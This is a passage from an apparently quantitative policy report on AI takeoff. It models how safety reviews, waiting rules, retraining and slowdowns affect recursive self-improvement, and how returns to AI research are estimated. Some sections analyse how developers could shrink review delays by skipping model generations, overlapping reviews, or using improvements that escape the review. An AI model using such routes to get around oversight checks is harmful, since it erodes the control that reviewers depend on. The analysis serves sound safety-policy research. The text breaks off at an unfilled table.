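The single delay, the loss of speed and the repeated review each delay the first generation by a month. The single delay moves the end date to month 9, and the loss of speed moves it to month 10. With the repeated review there is no end date, because every generation takes at least a month. The tenth generation, which would take about six hours without a review, takes a month and six hours.

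A very short review also removes the end date but makes little practical difference. If the review takes one day, the twentieth generation is finished after 8.7 months, sooner than with the 20 per cent loss of speed. A three-day review delays that generation by about as much as the loss of speed does, and a one-month review delays it until month 28. If each generation doubles software, about twenty generations fit below the lowest ceiling on software that Forethought considers.

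The example assumes very strong feedback. If each generation doubles software and takes half as long as the one before, φ is 2, compared with 1.05 for Davidson and Houlden's median values. A more moderate comparison starts with a 30-day doubling at p = 0.3, as in the earlier tables, and adds a one-week halt for review after each doubling. After 30 doublings, the reviews have added 210 days at any r. A constant 20 per cent slowdown adds far more than that at r = 0.6, but less at r = 1.2 and less still at r = 2.4. In this comparison, stronger feedback increases the time added by the reviews relative to the slowdown, because it shortens the research but not the reviews.

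### Waiting to use a new model

Research need not stop during a review. Under a waiting rule like Anthropic's, it continues with the previous model. Li and colleagues analyse a delay of this kind. In their model, the difficulty of finding ideas depends on the current software level, but AI labour depends on the level a time d earlier:

Ȧ(t) = c · A(t)^(1−β) · A(t − d)^p

The delay removes the singularity here too. If B = A^β, then B grows at a rate proportional to B(t − d)^r. Over the next interval of length d, this rate depends only on levels that software has reached by the start of that interval. These levels are finite, so B is finite at the end of the interval, and the same argument applies to the next interval.

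If r is above 1, growth is still faster than exponential. In the long run, the logarithm of A grows by a factor of r in each interval of length d. With a three-month delay and their illustrative r of 1.39, the number of doublings so far itself doubles about every 6.4 months.

The delay can still be large at finite levels of capability. Without a wait, software in their example improves a thousandfold in about 15.5 months, shortly before the singularity. With a three-month wait, solving the equation gives only a tenfold improvement by the time the singularity would otherwise have occurred, and a thousandfold improvement after about 33 months. A constant proportional cost would need to cut research speed by more than half to cause the same delay.

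Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reaches a similar conclusion by asking whether a small lead in capability grows or fades from one development cycle to the next. The lead grows if the "recursive reproduction number" is above 1. For the law of motion, with capability measured by the logarithm of A, this number is p/β, which is r. It doesn't depend on the length of the wait, so a wait doesn't change the threshold for acceleration.

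A wait of length d does limit how quickly the lead can grow, because the growth rate cannot exceed ln(r)/d however fast research becomes. Most of the effect comes late, when research is already fast. At r = 1.2 and β = 0.25, a one-month wait reduces the growth rate of a small lead by about 17 per cent when software is doubling once a month, and by about 66 per cent when it is doubling ten times a month.

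In Burtsev's model, a review that blocks useful improvements has a different effect from one that only postpones them, because the reproduction number, r, includes the fraction of potential gains that passes evaluation and reaches the next system. At r = 1.2, permanently losing a sixth of those gains would reduce r to 1 and end the amplification, even if the review took no time.

Growth without a singularity is not necessarily safe. Ord points out that a constant tenfold speed-up would produce a decade of progress each year without changing the shape of the curve.

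### How developers could reduce the delay

A developer that must stop for every new model has a reason to build fewer models with larger improvements. In the four-month example, the third and fourth generations take 3.5 months with their reviews. If the developer skips the model in between and makes both improvements with the AI it already has, at a month each, the larger jump takes three months, including a single review. The same approach would have taken nine months instead of eight for the first two generations. Combining two generations saves time once the review is longer than half the generation time.

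Larger jumps don't restore the singularity, because each is still finite, but they let software grow faster than one doubling per review. They may also make each review less useful. Ord warns that large jumps between models during recursive self-improvement would leave society no chance to learn from the harm done by moderately powerful ones. A rule requiring a check at each capability threshold, as Altman and Brockman propose, gives developers less reason to skip models than a rule requiring a check for each release.

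Reviews can also overlap with development. Suppose researchers may use a model while it is under review, but the company can review only one model at a time and cannot finish the next one before the current review ends. After the first few generations, each generation takes as long as a review, instead of a review plus the research. The tenth generation in the example would be ready for review after about 14 months, compared with 17 if research stopped during each review. If the company could also run any number of reviews at once, the reviews would not slow the loop, and the end date would return to month 8. Each model would complete its review a month after the company built it. OpenAI's proposed safety cases for training runs could fit either pattern.

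AI may also shorten the reviews. If each review takes a quarter as long as the research, it takes one month in the first generation, two weeks in the second and one week in the third. The delay is then a constant proportional safety cost, and the total rises from eight months to ten, as it does with a 20 per cent loss of speed.

Reviews that shorten more slowly than the research may or may not remove the end date. If the nth review takes 1/n months, the first ten add 2.9 months, but the total grows without limit, so there is no end date. If it takes 1/n² months, all the reviews together add about 1.6 months, and there is still an end date. The Zeno condition thus applies to the reviews as well as to the research. Some checks probably have a minimum length, for example if people have to read the evidence or testers need to watch a model's behavior over several weeks.

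Finally, some improvements may not count as a new model. A company can write better prompts and tools for an existing model, or make it cheaper to run, without another training run. Li and colleagues say their result does not cover systems with an additional feedback channel that works instantly.

How large would such a channel have to be? Let w be the share of the gain in AI labour that escapes the wait, measured as an elasticity. Labour then depends on A(t)^w · A(t − d)^(1−w), and the singularity returns only if pw is greater than β, which means

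w > 1/r

At r = 1.2, a singularity requires more than 83 per cent of the gain to avoid the delay, and at r = 2.4 more than 42 per cent. If a smaller share avoids it, progress still speeds up, but the delayed part prevents a singularity. Ord doubts that quick improvements alone could sustain an explosion. An AI system could redesign its own tools in seconds, but he expects the gains to run out soon if the model itself stays the same.

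### Retraining as a natural minimum

Even without any safety review, the time it takes to train a model might prevent a singularity. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough research note by Tom Davidson, puts the training time for a leading AI system at about three months. If that time never fell, each model generation would take at least three months.

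Davidson argues that developers could use some of their software progress to shorten training. When training becomes twice as efficient, they can train a better model with the same compute, or an equally good one with half the compute in half the time. Suppose software has to double five times before research becomes twice as fast. Developers then use a sixth doubling to halve the training time, so the whole cycle becomes twice as fast after six doublings instead of five, and acceleration takes about 20 per cent longer. In an aggressive case where research speed doubles with every doubling of software, acceleration takes twice as long.

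In the notation used here, this lowers the feedback exponent from φ to 2 − 1/φ, which is above 1 whenever φ is. Retraining therefore weakens the feedback but does not end acceleration. A singularity still occurs because the calculation lets training time fall to zero. The calculation also assumes that developers can finish a training run sooner by spreading it over enough chips. Davidson concedes that retraining could slow progress much more if they can't.

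The effect is larger if AI takes over research suddenly, before developers have shortened their training runs. Forethought simulates this with a spreadsheet in which half of the compute improves algorithms and the other half continually retrains the AI. If software must double three times for research speed to double, the explosion takes about five months without retraining. With retraining, it takes 16 months if training runs initially last 100 days, and 10 months if they initially last 30. So the starting length of a training run can matter more than one would expect from the 20 per cent estimate.

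Davidson and Houlden's later simulations for Forethought use the gradual version, and including retraining hardly changes the results. The chance of fitting at least three years of AI progress into one year is 57 per cent with retraining and 56 per cent without. For at least ten years of progress, the chances are 19 and 17 per cent. One reason retraining doesn't lower these chances is that the adjustment works in both directions. When progress slows, developers can let training take longer, so progress slows less sharply. Another is that the estimate of the initial speed of research already includes training time.

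Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. He considers it plausible that growth would speed up as AI shortens each generation, settle into a fast exponential once generation times reach their minimum, and then level off near a ceiling. In that case, there would be no singularity even without a safety review. Stopping research for each review would slow the exponential phase by a constant percentage. A 14-day review gives m = 0.87 if the minimum generation time is 90 days, and m = 0.33 if it is seven days.

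Most improvements that a review could miss need no retraining. Davidson leaves gains in runtime efficiency and post-training out of his calculations, but says they could allow a very fast takeoff without training new models from scratch. A long training time is therefore not a reliable substitute for a review, and a review required only for large training runs would miss these improvements.

### Disclosing generation times

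Ord suggests requiring leading laboratories to report their current generation times, especially for pretraining and for RL with verifiable rewards, which trains models on tasks where a program can check the answer. Outsiders could then see whether generation times are getting shorter. They cannot reliably infer this from the pace of progress alone, because if each new model brings a larger improvement, the doubling time can fall towards zero while the generation time stays at six months.

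Rising growth rates also do not establish whether a singularity will occur. If a measure of intelligence grew by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the one after that, growth would be faster than exponential, but continuing the pattern would never produce a singularity. Ord adds that no measurement over a limited period can settle the question without strong assumptions about what happens later.

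A company would have to say which loop it is reporting, because a single average would hide the differences between loops. Ord's examples range from seconds, for an AI that redesigns its own tools, to decades, for a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips.

To calculate the effect of a safety review, outsiders would also need to know how long the review takes and whether capabilities research continues during it. Suppose a company reports a generation time of 120 days, including 30 for review. If capabilities research stops during those 30 days, m is 0.75. If it continues at full speed with the new model, m is 1, provided the review doesn't delay the next training run. Figures for several generations would show whether research time is shrinking while review time stays the same.

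## Estimating the returns to research

Researchers estimate r from the human-driven phase by dividing the growth rate of software by that of research effort. If software doubled every nine months and the number of researchers doubled every 12.6 months, software doubled 1.4 times for each doubling of researchers, which suggests an r of 1.4. The estimate depends on what counts as software and as research effort, and on whether a ratio from years of rapid compute growth still holds when compute stops growing.

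### Dividing two growth rates

Under the law of motion, software grows at the rate g_A = a · R^λ · A^(−β). Taking logarithms and differentiating with respect to time gives

d ln g_A / dt = λ · g_R − β · g_A

where g_R is the growth rate of the research input R. When software grows at a constant rate, the left side is zero, so

g_A / g_R = λ/β

The division gives λ/β only on this steady path. The ratio is lower than λ/β if software progress is speeding up and higher if it is slowing. With Davidson and Houlden's median values, λ = 0.6 and β = 0.25, λ/β is 2.4. If research input and software both triple in a year, the ratio is only 1. The two numbers are consistent only if the growth rate of software is itself rising, initially by about 38 per cent a year.

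Cunningham and colleagues think a steady path is a reasonable benchmark for the past, because algorithmic progress has been fairly smooth. They don't expect it to remain a reasonable benchmark if AI speeds up research. With λ = 0.6 and inputs that triple every year, software growth takes about a year to close half the gap to a new steady rate, so the ratio can be misleading for several years after input growth changes.

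Even on a steady path, λ/β is not yet r. It measures the return when labour and compute grow together, whereas r measures the return to cognitive labour alone:

r = α · λ/β

At α = 0.5, a measured ratio of 1.4 gives an r of 0.7. The ratio also overstates r when the denominator counts only researchers, if experiment compute grew as fast as the number of researchers. Software growth divided by researcher growth then still equals λ/β, and reading it as r credits the researchers with progress that came from compute.

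### Weighting the inputs by spending

To find g_R, Cunningham and colleagues weight the growth of each input by its share of research spending:

g_R = S_L · g_L + S_E · g_E + S_K · g_K

L is human researchers, E is compute for experiments, and K is compute that runs AI researchers. Spending shares are again used as estimates of elasticities. Suppose a company spends a third of its research budget on staff and two-thirds on experiments. If the number of staff doubles each year and compute for experiments grows 3.3-fold, research input grows 2.8-fold a year. If the number of staff triples instead, research input grows 3.2-fold.

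One could also subtract the rise in input prices from the growth of total research spending, but no existing price index fits AI research, where compute prices fall quickly and wages don't.

Since the true shares are unknown, Cunningham and colleagues assume that research input triples every year. They also have software efficiency tripling every year, based on a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues, who found that the compute needed to pretrain a model to a given level falls by two-thirds a year. The return to research is then ln(3)/ln(3), or 1.

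The denominator may already be out of date. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. That share must have started at 1 per cent or less, so K was too small to matter when Ho and colleagues made their estimate. It may now be large enough to matter.

Estimates of the numerator differ more. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, puts pretraining progress at 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold for frontier models. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker estimate that all software progress, including gains made after pretraining, is 3.5-fold a year, and Ho, in 2026, estimates tenfold. The table divides each estimate by a research input that triples every year.

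| Software covered | Improvement per year | λ/β | r at α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, small models | 1.5-fold | 0.37 | 0.18 |
| Pretraining, frontier models | 2.5-fold | 0.83 | 0.42 |
| Pretraining, value used by Cunningham and colleagues | 3-fold | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| All software, lower estimate | 3.5-fold | 1.14 | 0.57 |
| All software, higher estimate | 10-fold | 2.10 | 1.05 |

These values of r count a doubling of training efficiency as one doubling of software. Developers can also use the gain to train a smarter model, and Forethought estimates that this is worth about two doublings. Applying that factor doubles the table's last column and brings the value in the middle row to exactly 1.

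### Estimates from the number of researchers

The usual starting point is *Estimating Idea Production*, in which Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) compare ways of fitting the law of motion to data. They consider the ratio of growth rates a rough estimate, and linear regression good if there is enough data. Their own methods treat progress as a random process with a trend, small fluctuations and occasional jumps. They fit this process by maximum likelihood when data are plentiful and by Bayesian inference when data are scarce.

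Jumps matter because a single discovery can account for most of the improvement in a short record. The open-source chess engine Stockfish improved gradually from 2013, then jumped in 2020 when its developers introduced neural networks. A simple ratio would count that jump as part of the normal return to effort.

Choosing a measure of research input is harder. For chess engines, a researcher could count the people working on the best programs or everyone working on game-playing software. In a young field the narrow group grows much faster, which makes the estimated returns lower. Erdil and colleagues report that often no measure of research effort fits the data significantly better than assuming that effort has no effect, so the data are a poor basis for choosing between inputs, let alone for estimating an exponent precisely.

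Epoch AI used the number of researchers as its input. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, in Forethought's report on whether automated research would cause a software explosion, collect the results:

| Field | Estimated return |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan under fixed constraints) | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Data efficiency in reinforcement learning | 1.6 |
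| Boolean satisfiability (finding inputs that make a logical formula true) | 3.5 |

Eth and Davidson give most weight to their estimate for image recognition, which puts the return between 0.8 (5th percentile) and 2.4 (95th percentile). They also try a cruder calculation for algorithms in general. The median class of algorithm became 28 per cent more efficient each year on large problems, while programming jobs and computer science degrees in the United States grew by about 7 per cent a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives a return of 4, though they warn against taking that figure too seriously.

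They guess that r is between 1 and 4 after allowing for smarter models and improvements after pretraining. Holding hardware constant lowers the guess to between 0.5 and 2.

### How Forethought gets from 1.4 to 1.2

Davidson and Houlden's later report for Forethought makes the adjustments one at a time, starting from the image recognition figure.

| Adjustment | Reason | r afterwards |
|---|---|---|
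| None | Image recognition, 2012 to 2022 | 1.4 |
| × 2 | More efficient training also makes models smarter | 2.8 |
| × 1.45 | Fine-tuning, prompting and tools add further gains | 4 |
| × 0.75 | Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| × 9/16 | Researchers no longer find easy gains at each new scale of hardware | 1.7 |
| − 0.5 | Returns worsen by 2030 as software approaches its limits | 1.2 |

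The final value is close to the first only because large corrections in opposite directions nearly cancel. The factor of 2 is a compromise between small machine-learning experiments, which suggest 1.7, and studies of human productivity, which suggest 2.5. With the same 30 per cent reduction at the end, a factor of 1.7 gives an r of about 1.0, and a factor of 2.5 gives 1.5.

The correction for experiment compute matters as much. If all such compute counts, and it grew as fast as the number of researchers, the right factor is α, or 0.5, and r ends at 0.8. Davidson and Houlden use a milder factor because they think the most useful experiments are nearly as large as the best models. Those models have grown along with the compute, so researchers could not run more such experiments than before. If only these large experiments matter, no correction is needed, and r ends at 1.6. Their factor of 0.75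 is halfway between the two cases.

The range of 0.4 to 3.6 comes from dividing and multiplying the median by three. It reflects the authors' judgement and is not a statistical confidence interval. They spread the probability evenly over the logarithm of r, which gives r a 58 per cent chance of being above 1.

### Does compute limit research?

The formula r = α · λ/β assumes an elasticity of substitution, σ, of 1 between labour and experiment compute. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, derive the condition for explosive software growth at other values, with compute fixed:

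| How easily labour replaces compute | Condition for explosive growth | At λ = 0.6, α = 0.5 and β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| σ above 1 | λ/β above 1 | Met, at 2.4 |
| σ = 1 | α · λ/β above 1 | Met, at 1.2 |
| σ below 1 | β below 0 | Not met |

When σ is below 1, compute limits research even if labour is abundant, so growth explodes only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider this condition fairly implausible, because under it a constant number of human researchers could also cause an explosion.

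They estimate σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If compute and researchers can easily substitute for each other, companies should have responded by buying far more compute per employee. These companies did, which gives an estimate of 2.58 for σ.

A second version replaces raw compute with the number of experiments a company could run near the size of its best model. Each experiment became more expensive as models grew, even though compute became cheaper. The estimated elasticity is then −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that companies need researchers and large experiments in fixed proportions.

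The data are too limited to show which of the two versions is right. They contain 27 observations, one for each company and year, and the staff figures don't separate researchers from other employees. No series for research compute was available, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it always equalled a third of training compute, the ratio The Information reported for OpenAI in 2024. Under this assumption, the number of large experiments stays constant throughout the data, but a company that needed them in fixed proportion to its staff would have run more as it hired. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this could make the second estimate badly wrong.

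The one-to-three ratio of experiment compute to training compute is doubtful. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent 90 per cent of its research and development compute in 2024 on experiments and 10 per cent on final training runs. That would be a ratio of nine to one, though the categories may not match exactly.

Much of the disagreement is about which experiments are informative. Better software lets researchers run more experiments of a given size on the same chips, as Eth and Davidson point out. But it doesn't let them run more experiments at the frontier, because a company that also uses the software gains to train better models increases the size of frontier experiments by the same proportion. Small experiments can partly substitute for large ones. For example, OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute.

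In Whitfill and Wu's model, however, being able to extrapolate from experiments a thousandth of the size increases the number of useful experiments a thousandfold only once, which leaves the conditions in the table unchanged. To change them, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at extrapolating.

In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) call the evidence on compute mixed and say more data is needed to settle the question. Tadepalli's model leaves out experiment compute, so its thresholds apply only if compute doesn't become the limit first.

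### Do software gains depend on scale?

Fixed compute could also lower r by limiting the size of the models that researchers improve. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by training models of different sizes, comparing a modern transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an LSTM, a common design before 2017, and with a "retro" transformer that lacks later improvements. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM was relatively small at low compute and grew with scale. Improvements that help equally at every scale added only small gains.

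Most calculations of software progress assume that an algorithm saves the same proportion of compute at every size. Cunningham and colleagues think the experiments disprove this. Part of what looked like a return to research therefore came from scaling up, and would disappear if scaling stopped.

Forethought corrects for this problem with a factor of 9/16. The factor comes from image recognition, where OpenAI found that efficiency doubled every 16 months when measured at a fixed level of performance, while Epoch AI's analysis found that it doubled every nine months. Gundlach and colleagues estimate a larger gap between small and frontier models, with software improving only 0.44 times as fast at small scale. Using 0.44 instead of 9/16 in Forethought's calculation would lower r from 1.2 to about 0.9. The drop would be smaller if a limit on compute led researchers to algorithms that need less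 of it.

### The 15 per cent threshold

The estimates so far require a guess about how many extra researchers a smarter model is worth. Cunningham and colleagues avoid it by measuring research effort per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Their threshold of 15 per cent per point comes from the condition

return to research × research effort gained per point × points gained from better software > 1

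They set the return to research at 1, based on the ratio of growth rates. For the last term, they use the relationship between training compute and index scores, which implies a gain of 6.5 points for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of compute, or about 4.5 points per doubling. If better software raises scores as much as extra compute does, research effort has to rise by 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent, for each point gained.

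To see how close developers are, the paper compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Studies from the start of that period had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Later, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. Spreading a fourfold gain over 16 points gives ln(4)/16, or roughly 9 per cent per point.

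That is a generous reading. People tend to overestimate such gains, and a METR survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. Research effort also rises by less than engineers' productivity, because research needs compute as well. If labour has a weight of one half, a fourfold gain in labour only doubles research effort, which is about 4 per cent per point.

The threshold is uncertain too. If software improves tenfold a year, as in Ho's estimate, the return to research is 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7 per cent, below the generous reading. If software improves 2.5-fold a year, the threshold rises to about 18 per cent. The comparison suggests that software progress was not yet sustaining its own acceleration, but using a different published growth rate can reverse that conclusion.

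Cunningham and colleagues expect the 9 per cent figure to rise because the same gain in capability matters more when AI is already useful. GPT-5 improved on GPT-4 in ways that changed research, whereas GPT-2 was hardly more useful to researchers than GPT-1. An average over 16 points also hides a recent increase. Anthropic reported that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In tests of research decisions, Mythos Preview chose better than human researchers 64 per cent of the time, up from 50 per cent for the Claude models of 2025.

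Their model also gives a reason. If effective AI labour depends on both the quality and the number of AI researchers, the research effort gained per point is

γ · S_K

where S_K is the share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers. The parameter γ measures how much extra running compute one point of capability is worth, and older estimates put it between 0.15 and 0.3. A company that spends 10 per cent of its research budget on AI labour would gain at most 3 per cent per point. At γ = 0.3, it would cross the threshold when AI labour took slightly more than half of the budget. At γ = 0.15, it would not cross it even if AI labour took the whole budget. No company publishes S_K, but OpenAI's 100-fold increase in coding inference suggests that it is growing fast.

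Some evidence points in the other direction. METR measured how much AI agents could speed up the training of a small language model, NanoGPT, as spending on them increased. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars per run, while spending on human contributors continued to produce improvements. The result for agents comes from a single run on one task. If it is typical, running more of today's agents increases research by a much smaller proportion than it increases spending.

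Chan and colleagues agree that productivity gains have not reached the threshold, but think newer systems are probably approaching it. They report that the share of Anthropic's research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision had risen to 26 per cent by August 2026. This share measures automation rather than research effort gained per point, so it can't go directly into the formula.

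### Can historical data settle the question?

Chan and colleagues conclude that diminishing returns would probably not prevent an intelligence explosion, but they stress that the data are limited and the models simplified. They rely mainly on estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who found central values between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI. The 90 per cent intervals are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, so the first two include 1.

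These estimates measure research effort by the number of people publishing papers. Compute was also growing, so the estimates are closer to λ/β than to r. If labour has a weight of α = 0.5, the central values become 0.6 to 0.95, and if its weight is only a third, they become 0.4 to 0.63. Chan and colleagues don't make this correction because they ignore compute bottlenecks for simplicity, but they list compute growth among the reasons the true r may be lower.

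They also list reasons why r may be higher. Most estimates leave out improvements after pretraining, and a very large number of mediocre researchers may not replace one exceptional one. Counting authors could bias the estimate of r either way, because it leaves out people in neighbouring fields whose discoveries contribute.

Even an accurate estimate of r would not be enough to determine how quickly research accelerates, because that also depends on p. Averaging across the three subfields gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, the values Li and colleagues also use. From these values, Chan and colleagues calculate that fully automated research would become ten times faster in about a year and a half, starting from a doubling time of 4.5 months. With the same r but Forethought's p of 0.3, it would take about six years. Data on steady historical growth can't be used to choose between these cases because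 they determine only the ratio λ/β. A λ of 1.40 is also hard to accept, because it implies that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, even though researchers duplicate one another's work.

Even with perfect measurements, equations other than the law of motion could fit the same data, and economists have mostly tested the law on growth of a few per cent a year. Labour's elasticity could be 0.5 today and stay there, or it could fall as compute becomes the limiting factor, as it does when σ is 0.5. Ord's warning about measurements over a limited period therefore also applies to r.

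Forethought's simulations already include a steady decline in r, so if r starts at 1.2, it stays above 1 for only a sixth of the distance to the software ceiling. If the ceiling is 11 orders of magnitude away, progress speeds up until software has improved about 70-fold, then slows down. If r started at 3.6, progress would keep accelerating for almost three-quarters of the distance.

Watching the start of an AI-driven phase would be of limited help in estimating r. At p = 0.3 and a first doubling of 30 days, the sixth doubling takes 25 days if r is 1.2 and 39 days if r is 0.8. That difference would be visible in clean data, but existing estimates are imprecise. Epoch AI's 95 per cent interval for the past doubling time of language-model efficiency runs from 5 to 14 months.

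### Experiments that could narrow the range

Ho and Whitfill argue that researchers have learned most of what they can from the existing records and should run experiments. A company could give research teams randomly chosen compute budgets and compare how much each team improves the software. Other experiments could test whether methods that work in small training runs also work in large ones, or measure how much progress comes from better data. Ho and Whitfill don't expect experiments to resolve everything, partly because testing a method at the frontier requires frontier-scale compute.

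Cunningham and colleagues suggest randomly varying both labour and compute, using AI labour in place of human labour to reduce the cost. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster their research would progress if they doubled the number of researchers, the compute, or both. Under the law of motion, progress would speed up by factors of 2^(λα), 2^(λ(1−α)) and 2^λ respectively. Expected gains of 23, 23 and 52 per cent would therefore imply λ = 0.6 and α = 0.5. The managers' answers would be opinions, but they would at least separate the two parameters, which historical growth rates cannot do.

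The survey would directly help estimate safety costs, because λ and α also determine how much research slows when a developer moves labour or compute to safety work. It would not provide an estimate of β, which is also needed to calculate r.

### Choosing values for a model

The published evidence doesn't settle whether r is above or below 1. Forethought's median estimate is 1.2, but a different correction for compute or scale brings it below 1. Simply dividing the growth rates gives values from 0.2 to 1.05, before any allowance for smarter models. A modeller should therefore report the effect of a safety cost for values of r on both sides of 1. The values 0.6, 1.2 and 2.4 cover most of Forethought's range. The modeller should also vary p, which ranges from 0.15 to 0.6 in Forethought's simulations.

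Estimates of r and of the slowdown from safety work should also use the same parameter values, because both depend on α. Suppose a modeller thinks compute matters more than Forethought assumes and lowers α from 0.5 to 0.2, with λ = 0.6 and β = 0.25. Then r falls from 1.2 to 0.48, and the slowdown from moving a fifth of cognitive labour to safety falls from 6.5 to 2.6 per cent. Raising α to 0.8 instead gives an r of 1.9 and a slowdown of 10.2 per cent.

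## Comparing the costs on the outcome that matters

A one-month pause delays the end of a takeoff by a month but may leave its fastest week as fast as before. A 20 per cent loss of speed slows that week too, yet may delay the end by less than a month. Neither measure "matters more" until the modeller has chosen an outcome. At least four are reasonable:

- the date on which AI reaches a milestone
- the fastest pace that progress reaches
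- the time AI spends between two levels of capability
- the lead of one developer over another.

### Twenty doublings

One example can serve for all four. Its starting values come from Forethought's simulations. Software doubles every three months before AI takes over the research, and full automation initially makes software progress eight times as fast, so the first doubling after automation takes 0.375 months, or about 11 days. p is 0.3 and compute stays fixed, as in the simulations' median case. The example leaves out the ceiling on software for now.

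Both starting values are rough. Davidson and Houlden began with the doubling time of training efficiency, which is eight or nine months. They shortened it to six months to allow for improvements after pretraining, then to three months because a smarter model is worth more to research than a second copy of the old one. For the speed-up, most of the estimates they collected were between 10 and 28. They chose a lower median of 8, with a range from 2 to 32, because weaker AI systems would already have found some of the easy improvements.

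At the recent rate, twenty doublings would take five years. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent AI progress to software and half to compute, so they amount to two and a half years of overall AI progress. The table shows how many months the twenty doublings take after automation, and how many months three safety measures add. The reviews stop research for two weeks after every fifth doubling.

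| | r = 0.7 | r = 1.2 | r = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety cost | 19.9 | 5.5 | 2.7 |
| Added by a one-month pause | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Added by a 20% loss of speed | 5.0 | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| Added by four two-week reviews | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |

### The date of a milestone

If the milestone is the twentieth doubling, the 20 per cent slowdown delays it more than any other measure at r = 0.7 and less than any other at r = 3. The slowdown causes a longer delay than the reviews only if r is below about 1, and a longer delay than the pause only if r is below about 1.6, the value at which the twenty doublings take four months.

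The initial speed-up can change this order as much as r can. If automation made software progress only twice as fast, every time in the first row would be four times as long. The slowdown would then add 19.9, 5.5 and 2.7 months at the three values of r, which is more time than the pause or the reviews would add in each case. With a 32-fold speed-up, the slowdown would add ten days at r = 1.2.

The time the reviews add depends on how many there are. A review after every doubling would add 9.2 months instead of 1.8, which is more than the slowdown adds in any column.

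### The fastest pace

Cunningham and colleagues give several reasons to care about pace as well as dates. Workers may find it harder to change jobs when technology changes quickly, and regulators and courts may fall behind. Developers also have less time to put safeguards in place if capabilities rise suddenly.

At r = 1.2, the twentieth doubling takes 5.9 days, and at r = 3 it takes about 20 hours. A pause changes neither figure, because progress afterwards depends on the software level, not the date. The 20 per cent slowdown raises them to 7.4 days and 25 hours. At r = 0.7, progress is fastest at the start, and the slowdown lengthens the first doubling from 11 days to 14.

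How much the reviews slow progress depends on the period measured. At r = 3, the last five doublings take five and a half days, followed by two weeks of review. The reviews don't change the speed of the fastest day, but they make progress over the whole cycle 72 per cent slower.

A regulator concerned about pace could instead cap the monthly rise in capability, which is one of the possible restrictions Ord lists. A cap that holds software to its initial pace of one doubling every 11 days adds no time at r = 0.7, 2.0 months at r = 1.2 and 4.8 months at r = 3. Unlike a constant slowdown, the cap adds more time when feedback is stronger, because it prevents more acceleration, so it is a rising cost in the earlier classification.

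### Years of progress in one year

Davidson and Houlden measure pace by counting how many years of AI progress, at the recent rate, fit into the fastest twelve months of a model run. They run the model many times with randomly drawn parameters. In 57 per cent of runs at least three years fit, and in 18 per cent at least ten years do, which they round to 60 and 20. It took three years to get from GPT-2 to ChatGPT. Because compute is fixed, three years of AI progress require six years of software progress, or 24 doublings.

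In a variant that also simulates the years before full automation, the chance of making three years of progress in one year is 59 per cent, and the chance of making ten is 32 per cent. The ten-year figure is higher than in the original model, probably because the variant uses a higher r and a more distant ceiling.

Progress in these simulations stays finite even when r starts above 1, because r falls steadily to zero at the ceiling, which Forethought puts 6 to 16 years of AI progress away. At eight software doublings per year of AI progress, this is 48 to 128 doublings. (The 20 to 53 doublings given earlier are doublings of training efficiency, which is a slower-moving measure.)

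In the median case, r starts at 1.2 and the ceiling is 88 doublings away. Progress speeds up for about 15 doublings, until r has fallen to 1, and is then a third faster than at the start. The fastest year contains 4.4 years of AI progress. A one-month pause in the middle of that year reduces this to 4.2, while a pause before that year has no effect on it. A constant 20 per cent slowdown reduces it to 3.8, and halving research speed to 2.5.

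If an "explosion" means three years of progress in one year, halving research speed prevents it in this case. If it means that progress accelerates by itself, halving the speed doesn't prevent it, because progress still speeds up over the same 15 doublings. If it means singular growth, as in Cunningham and colleagues' definition, the ceiling prevents it with or without a safety cost.

The published results also show how much a constant proportional slowdown would change the odds. At a third of normal speed, a year yields the progress that would otherwise take four months. Davidson and Houlden report at least three years of progress in four months in 41 per cent of runs, and at least ten years in 12 per cent. Cutting research speed by two-thirds would therefore lower the chance of at least three years of progress in one year from 57 to 41 per cent, and of at least ten years from 18 to 12 per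 cent. The odds change so little because the initial speed-up could be anything from 2 to 32, and in the fastest runs a third of the speed is still very fast.

When r starts above 1, a ceiling also removes the upper limit on the lag from a constant slowdown. Progress becomes slow again near the ceiling, so the lag at the last milestones can be very long.

### Time between two capability levels

Some ranges of AI capability may be more dangerous than others. For example, AI systems may be able to help with a biological attack before anyone has used AI to build good defences. The time spent in such a range could matter more than when it begins.

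Suppose the critical range runs from the tenth doubling to the twentieth. The table gives the months spent in it, again without a ceiling.

| | r = 0.7 | r = 1.2 | r = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
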